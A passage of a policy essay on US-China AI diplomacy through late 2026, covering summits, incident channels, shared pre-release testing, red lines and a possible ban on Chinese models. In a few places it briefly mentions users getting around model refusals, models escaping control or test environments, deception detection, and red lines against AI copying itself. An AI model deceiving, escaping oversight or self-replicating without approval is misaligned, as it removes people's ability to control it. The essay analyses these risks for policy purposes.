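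Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, distinguishes limiting leakage from getting countries to join a treaty. A carbon charge at the border can limit leakage, but other countries can still free-ride. To make them join, trade restrictions have to hurt them more than joining would.

Barrett also shows that promising to do more if others follow is often too weak an incentive. In 1992 the European Community offered to introduce a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same, but dropped the plan when they refused. Before the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement, Europe offered to cut its emissions by 15% if the others matched it, but settled for 8%. The other countries lost nothing by turning down either offer.

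### Proving restraint before gaining the power

Nixon and Bush gave up weapons they already had, but a state close to building powerful AI would have to give up the use of something it doesn't have yet. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use such AI to destroy them, and so give them less reason to attack first.

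A promise alone may not be enough, because penalties that look severe today may seem trivial to a country that dominates the world. A small model in the paper shows how large the penalty would have to be. Breaking the promise costs the United States *m*, and dominance is worth $V_D$ to an aggressive government. That government keeps its word only if

$$m \ge V_D$$

If a government values dominance at 100 and its reputation at 20, it breaks the promise. The promise also doesn't help the rival identify a peaceful government, because an aggressive one would say the same thing to avoid being attacked. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't solve this. The money is gone whatever the government does later, and an aggressive government has even more reason to spend it, since it gains more from being left alone.

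Osgood's method has a similar weakness here. Small steps can build trust when each side expects to need the other's cooperation in the next round, but a state that expects to dominate its rival may not care about the next round.

Patell and Guest consider a wide range of measures, including these:

| Measure | How it would restrain the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Officials would repeat and explain their intentions | Talk is cheap |
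| Respect for sovereignty in a model's specification, the document that sets out its intended behaviour | The model would refuse to help destroy another state | Users can get around refusals, and developers can retrain the model |
| A stronger role for Congress in war | A president would find it harder to strike first | A very fast or covert attack might escape the rules |
| AI chips in another country's territory | That country could seize or destroy them after a violation | The United States might take them back by force |
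| "Active shields", weapons that work only after an attack | The United States could not use them to strike first | Either side might fool the sensors |
| Automatic shutdown of important American systems after a first strike | An attack would be costly for the attacker | A false alarm could trigger it |

The first three could start soon, but they would bind the government only loosely. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, defined a significant conflict partly as more than a week of combat by members of the armed forces. An attack run by AI might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

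The last three could bind a government more tightly, but Patell and Guest call them speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today. Putting chips abroad looks the most practical, because American companies could keep using them remotely. Automatic punishment has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint by one member would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

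They judge that no near-term measure would be enough alone, though several together might be. A rival that felt certain of American domination would be hard to reassure without technical breakthroughs. A less certain rival may need much less reassurance, perhaps only until it catches up or finds another way to defend itself. This is a reasonable case for starting with the modest measures, but these would become less reassuring as a rival's fear grew.

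### Where the comparisons fail for software

The United States could not have rebuilt its biological arsenal overnight after destroying it, but a laboratory could restore a deleted model from a hidden copy. Even if an inspector confirms that a model refuses to help with an attack, the developer can retrain it the next day or build a successor without those limits. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would also need to know that no other powerful model existed in secret. Publishing weights creates the opposite problem for Osgood's method, because a state can't withdraw them once they are public.

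The Montreal Protocol's trade limits would also be hard to apply to the products of AI. In 1993 its members decided not to restrict goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, because inspectors often could not detect any trace. A program written with a forbidden model may likewise look like any other program. Members of an AI treaty could more easily refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it.

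States also have less incentive to hold back on AI. Nixon gave up weapons his advisers considered nearly useless, and the makers of spray cans had cheap alternatives to CFCs, but nobody has a cheap substitute for a more capable AI model. Bidgood and Revill suggest that one-sided restraint has better prospects once weapons development has levelled off, and in late 2026 AI development is far from levelling off.

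In one respect, a one-sided pause is safer for AI than it was for weapons, because a rival that copies the leader also slows down when the leader pauses. The Soviet biological weapons programme didn't depend on copying American progress.

Secrecy may be a greater danger than the earlier whistleblower calculation suggested. Biopreparat employed far more than the 200 people in that example, yet its full scale stayed hidden for about 15 years, though most employees may have known only their own part of the work. Gan notes that the nuclear and ozone agreements relied on terms the parties could check. The biological convention did not rely on such terms. A covert AI project might also need far fewer people than Biopreparat did.

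## What the United States and China have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed in writing to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Neither had promised to slow the development of any model or delay its release.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra led the American side, and Yang Tao of the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. According to the two governments' separate accounts, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two governments did not hold a second round before Joe Biden's presidency ended.

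When they met in Lima that November, Biden and Xi did agree that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts. That is the most dangerous decision either state could hand to a machine. The agreement doesn't cover AI in the early-warning systems that leaders rely on to know whether an attack is under way, and neither state can check what the other has built into its command system.

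Under Trump, AI returned to the agenda gradually. Fortune (2025) reported that Xi listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among areas for cooperation when the two presidents met in October 2025. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, soon after a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit begins with an agreement to build a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". On July 21, Reuters reported plans for an official AI dialogue (Asia Times, 2026). The day before, the first reports had emerged that the administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models.

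Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry calls it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 talks, but the officials who negotiate tariffs led this session. These negotiators are more senior, but a trade dispute can more easily disrupt their work on AI.

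Xi's visit produced the most definite texts so far. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which says the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits and will hold the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the AI Dialogue and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both versions include a channel for incidents. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

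Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list contains no such agreement and still refers to AI. The difference could matter a great deal for a promise to stop something, though it matters little for a promise to talk. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people, so a limit on "SI" could cover every chatbot or no existing model, depending on whose definition applied.

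### What Shenzhen added

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering major military actions and operations. The first description would require a person's involvement whenever a drone picks a target, while the second might only require a general to approve the campaign.

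China's account doesn't mention military AI. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as something Trump accepted. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

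| Meeting | What it produced on AI | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of concerns | Separate accounts, no joint text |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both governments' written accounts |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Coordination on safety, and AI under human control | China's written account, as Xi's view |
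| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails", with no published details | Press reports |

It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On November 10 Bessent expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. No public account of a separate session had appeared by early December. Officials may have held one quietly in Shenzhen, where Bessent was present, or treated the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Either way, they published no testing methods, definition of an incident or date for another round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the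 G20 summit in Miami.

### What each government wants and fears

Trump has been willing to talk about AI but not to slow it down. On September 24, the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi said that AI must always stay under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the two statements and reports that Trump told the United Nations that week that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

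Bessent's position is similar but more flexible. He expects the need to manage new risks to grow as AI advances, yet he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The dialogue fits both beliefs because it includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Washington seems to want protection against accidents and misunderstandings without losing speed.

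Beijing's main request is for looser chip controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi's top requests for the September summit. Instead, the Commerce Department tightened its rules three days before Shenzhen. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times think Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. They expect more controls, which they think will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. That prediction is consistent with Bessent's remark that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy.

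China also has a reason to distrust limits on AI itself. If both countries stopped at their current levels, the United States would stay ahead. A rule against models above a certain capability would bind American companies first, but Chinese officials might worry that those companies had already privately built one. So a Chinese government that feared losing control of AI could still refuse a limit that seemed to preserve its rival's advantage.

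Beijing's interest in open release conflicts with its desire to control what AI does and who benefits from it. Open weights win foreign users for Chinese models and support China's claim to share AI with poorer countries. In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. But the government also proposed new export controls in October, and the two House committees cite reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to China's best models.

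These reports don't show that Beijing fears catastrophe, and it may simply want to keep its best technology from rivals. Anyone can download a model's weights once they are published, so a rule that really kept them from foreigners would also have to stop Chinese developers from publishing them at home. China could therefore give Washington much of what it wants on misuse for purely commercial or strategic reasons. But Beijing could drop the rule as soon as open release looked more profitable. Negotiations could help by turning a policy China already finds attractive into a commitment others can rely on.

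### Six proposals, from narrow to broad

An agreement is more likely to last if both governments believe the danger is real, both gain from the agreement, and each can see whether the other is complying and has time to respond if it isn't. The table shows how far the main ideas for next steps meet these conditions.

| Proposal | Shared belief in the danger | Gains for both | Visible compliance | Time to respond |
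|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of testing methods | Enough | Yes | Partly | Hardly needed |
| Incident notices | Enough | Yes | Partly | Hours or days |
| Shared tests before open release | Strong for biology, weaker for hacking | Yes, if American models are covered too | Yes | None for a model already published |
| Neutral testing body | Requires agreed limits | Yes, if it protects secrets | Only for models it receives | Depends on the rule it enforces |
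| Red lines | Varies by subject | Varies by subject | Better for abilities than for uses | Varies by subject |
| Pause in development | Lacking | Disputed | Poor | About seven months, and shrinking |

**Exchange of testing methods.** Exchanging testing methods would require the least of either government, since each would learn how the other looks for dangerous abilities without having to reveal a model. Such exchanges could be more useful than they sound. In Gan's simulations, the risk left after the leader's pause fell greatly when the follower adopted half of the leader's progress on safety. Testing methods are only part of safety research, however, and some are dangerous to share. Developers can also use a good set of hacking problems to train a model to hack, and someone might learn to make a pathogen from a detailed biology test. The two countries could start with methods for detecting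 deception or attempts to escape a test environment, which are less useful to an attacker.

The September texts include a promise of a channel for incident notices, but Berkowitz notes that nobody knows what would count as an incident or how much each side would disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

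These details matter because a notice can reassure the other side, but once a channel exists, silence looks suspicious. Suppose AI agents from an American company break into a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a notice within a day after 80% of accidents, and would falsely report an accident after 20% of deliberate attacks. Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack would then fall from 50% to 20% if it received a notice, and rise to 80% if it didn't.

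That is a problem if companies are slow to detect what their models have done. OpenAI and Anthropic took days or weeks to discover their incidents in 2026. If Washington could send a timely notice after only 40% of accidents, a notice would lower Beijing's estimate only to 33%, and silence would still raise it to 57%. The channel therefore needs domestic rules requiring developers to monitor their systems and report quickly to their own government.

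A rule for reporting AI accidents also needs to define which accidents count. After the Chernobyl disaster, governments took five months to agree on a convention that requires a state to report a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect another state's safety. An AI rule could similarly require a notice whenever a system enters another organisation's network without permission and may have reached the other country. The other side also has to answer when contacted. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The planned memorandum between the two militaries would help, since an AI accident may look like a cyberattack and soldiers may be the first to respond.

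Under a shared testing agreement, developers in both countries would run the same tests, with the model's refusals removed, before publishing its weights. A model that exceeded an agreed limit would stay on its developer's servers. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper recommend that the two countries begin with open-weight models, and DeepSeek's new policy already comes close to such tests. Compliance is unusually easy to check because each country can download the other's published models and run the tests itself.

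The rule would have to cover American models as well, both for fairness and because an American company might publish an equally capable model within three months if only Chinese developers held back. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about 84 days.

Even a waiting period without a ban would be useful. Thirty days would let testers examine a model and warn the makers of vulnerable software. If defenders fix half of their remaining flaws every three months, they would fix 21% of the remaining flaws in that time. The Chinese developer would fall a month further behind in releasing open models, and could lose customers as a result, but its technical progress would not suffer.

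The agreement's weak point is the response to a violation, because nobody can recall a published model. The agreement therefore has to make a developer's government unwilling to allow the release. Suppose the agreement is worth 2 units to Beijing each quarter and a forbidden release is worth 5. Beijing then has reason to comply if it expects the agreement to last at least three more quarters and to end after a violation. It could plausibly expect this of an agreement that brings other benefits, but not of one that both governments expect to collapse at the next dispute over Taiwan.

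The United States and China may each doubt results from the other's laboratories, so a body in a third country could test models from both. Singapore is a possible host because in 2025 it brought together researchers from both countries to agree on priorities for safety research. The body could also test hosted models, which would let the United States offer something more valuable than restraint on its weaker open-weight models.

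The body could judge only the model it received. A company could submit a less dangerous version than the one it released or used itself. With open-weight models, anyone could later compare the published file with the tested one, but a hosted model can change without customers knowing. The body could also take a long time to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and it began work in July 1957. By comparison, Zhipu took about five months to follow Anthropic in producing models that can build complete exploits. A small joint project between existing institutes would be a more realistic start.

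**Red lines.** In March 2024, scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed several limits on AI. Among other things, they said no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out major cyberattacks on its own. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took a similar approach at the UN Security Council in September 2026. He suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify commitments. A global alert system would come only after that, whereas Washington and Beijing have started with alerts.

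A red line can concern what a model is able to do or what a state does with it. A tester with access to the model can measure its abilities, but a state's conduct is much harder to check. Both countries have already promised not to make biological weapons, with or without AI, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections and the Soviet Union broke it for years. The military understanding from Shenzhen is also hard to check. An outsider who watches a missile launch can't tell whether a person approved it, and a software update can remove the need for that approval the next day. Such a promise can still influence how officers train and what engineers build, but it would do little to reassure a government that expected the other to cheat.

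A pause in development could reduce the danger more than the other measures, but it is currently the furthest from meeting the conditions. Trump rejects a slowdown, and Amodei, who wants one, considers a complete stop infeasible. The power sensors and chip registries that would help verify a pause are not ready. If China could catch up with a paused United States in about seven months, the United States would have at most that long to detect a violation and respond.

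The smaller measures could improve these conditions over time. A few honest incident reports would give both governments the same evidence, which neither has now, about how often models escape control. Shared tests could show whether the two countries mean the same thing by "dangerous capability". But these benefits depend on the talks continuing, and more meetings don't guarantee that either side will accept a limit.

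### Would a ban help or hinder the talks?

The best argument that a ban would help is that threatening one would give Washington leverage. Beijing has little reason to negotiate over its open-weight models if Americans will use them anyway. Washington could threaten to close the American market, then offer to keep it open in return for shared tests.

Whether this works depends on the form of the restriction. Suppose a Chinese developer gains 20 units from access to American customers and loses 8 by complying with a safety limit.

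| American rule | Developer complies | Developer doesn't comply | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Ban on all Chinese models | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Access for models that pass the tests | 12 | 0 | +12 |

A ban on all Chinese models gives the developer no more reason to comply than an open market does. Only a rule that distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones changes the developer's choice. A ban on all Chinese models could also change that choice if Washington credibly promised to lift it in exchange for a Chinese release rule, but by the time it was lifted, many customers might have switched permanently to other models.

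The value of 20 for access may also be far too high, since Airbnb and DoorDash pay Chinese developers nothing. If access is worth only 5, even the conditional rule fails, because the developer loses 8 by complying. Chips are worth more to Beijing, so chip licences would be a stronger offer, but also a riskier one. Washington can't take back chips that have reached China, and those chips would shorten the time China needs to catch up, while Beijing could cancel a release rule in a day. Licensing the chips in small batches, each dependent on continued compliance, would limit the loss.

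Supporters can also argue that such rules would make American restraint more credible. If Washington required strict tests at home and kept out untested foreign models, it could maintain its rules without American companies losing customers to less careful competitors. Beijing would then have better reason to believe that the American limits would last. This argument supports equal rules for all models. A ban on Chinese models alone, by an administration whose own safety review is voluntary, would look more like protection for American companies.

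Opponents of a general ban worry mainly that it could convince officials in Beijing that American talk of safety is a trade weapon. Those officials might then refuse to discuss real dangers, or hide incidents that could justify further restrictions. Chinese state media already treated Amodei's proposed slowdown as containment, and the Chinese embassy objected even to the idea of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

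Beijing could also cancel the talks. It suspended climate talks and several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Because the AI dialogue began under the trade consultations, a ban on a leading Chinese export would give Beijing an obvious reason to suspend it too.

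Smaller restrictions have not had this effect so far. The Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from civilian federal systems in October, and the new chip rules came in the week of the Shenzhen summit, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. Beijing may have objected privately or given up less than it otherwise would have. Still, narrow limits on government systems and infrastructure appear compatible with talks. A general ban is a larger and more public step, so Beijing's response to the narrow limits is weak evidence of how it would respond to a ban.

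If the United States wants both protection and an agreement, it would do better to restrict Chinese models in critical systems now and make their wider access depend on tests that American models must also pass. Chinese developers would then have a way to keep their customers, and Beijing would have something to gain from a common standard.

### Other countries and politics at home

The United States and China could not prevent the open release of dangerous models by themselves. If their developers held back a dangerous model, a company in France or the Gulf might eventually publish one. Companies there are further behind, so a bilateral rule would still delay the danger, but by less as they caught up. A pause in AI development would need even more help from other countries, including the Netherlands and Taiwan on chipmaking and the Southeast Asian countries where Chinese companies rent computing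 power.

Many other countries fear being shut out. At the Security Council, Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the same body that concentration of AI in a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI. An agreement that reserved the best models for the United States and China would confirm these fears. To win support, the two countries could exempt less capable models and offer other states hosted access or help with cyber defence. Richer members of the Montreal Protocol similarly paid poorer ones to give up CFCs.

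American politics makes any exchange of concessions difficult. The House has voted by a wide margin for tighter limits on remote access to chips, so Congress would probably resist a deal that loosened them. Bessent has acknowledged differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the controls, though he later played down the disagreement. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump could make a less formal agreement on his own, but a new president could abandon it in January 2029, as Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety.

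AI companies also give the president differing views. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for shared rules, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Nvidia would rather sell more chips. Roytburg notes that the testing and verification Amodei and Altman propose would be easiest for a few rich companies to afford.

Xi faces no election and can keep a policy for longer, which makes a Chinese promise more durable in one respect. But China has no independent court, legislature or press that can expose a decision to break it. Parts of the Chinese government also want different things from AI. Commerce officials want exports, the internet regulator wants control over content, and local governments have invested in dozens of developers that compete by giving models away. A rule restricting open release would immediately hurt some of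 those local governments. Beijing is more likely to impose one if it also wants to keep its best models from foreign rivals, so the coming decision on export controls matters as much for open release as anything the two presidents said in Shenzhen.
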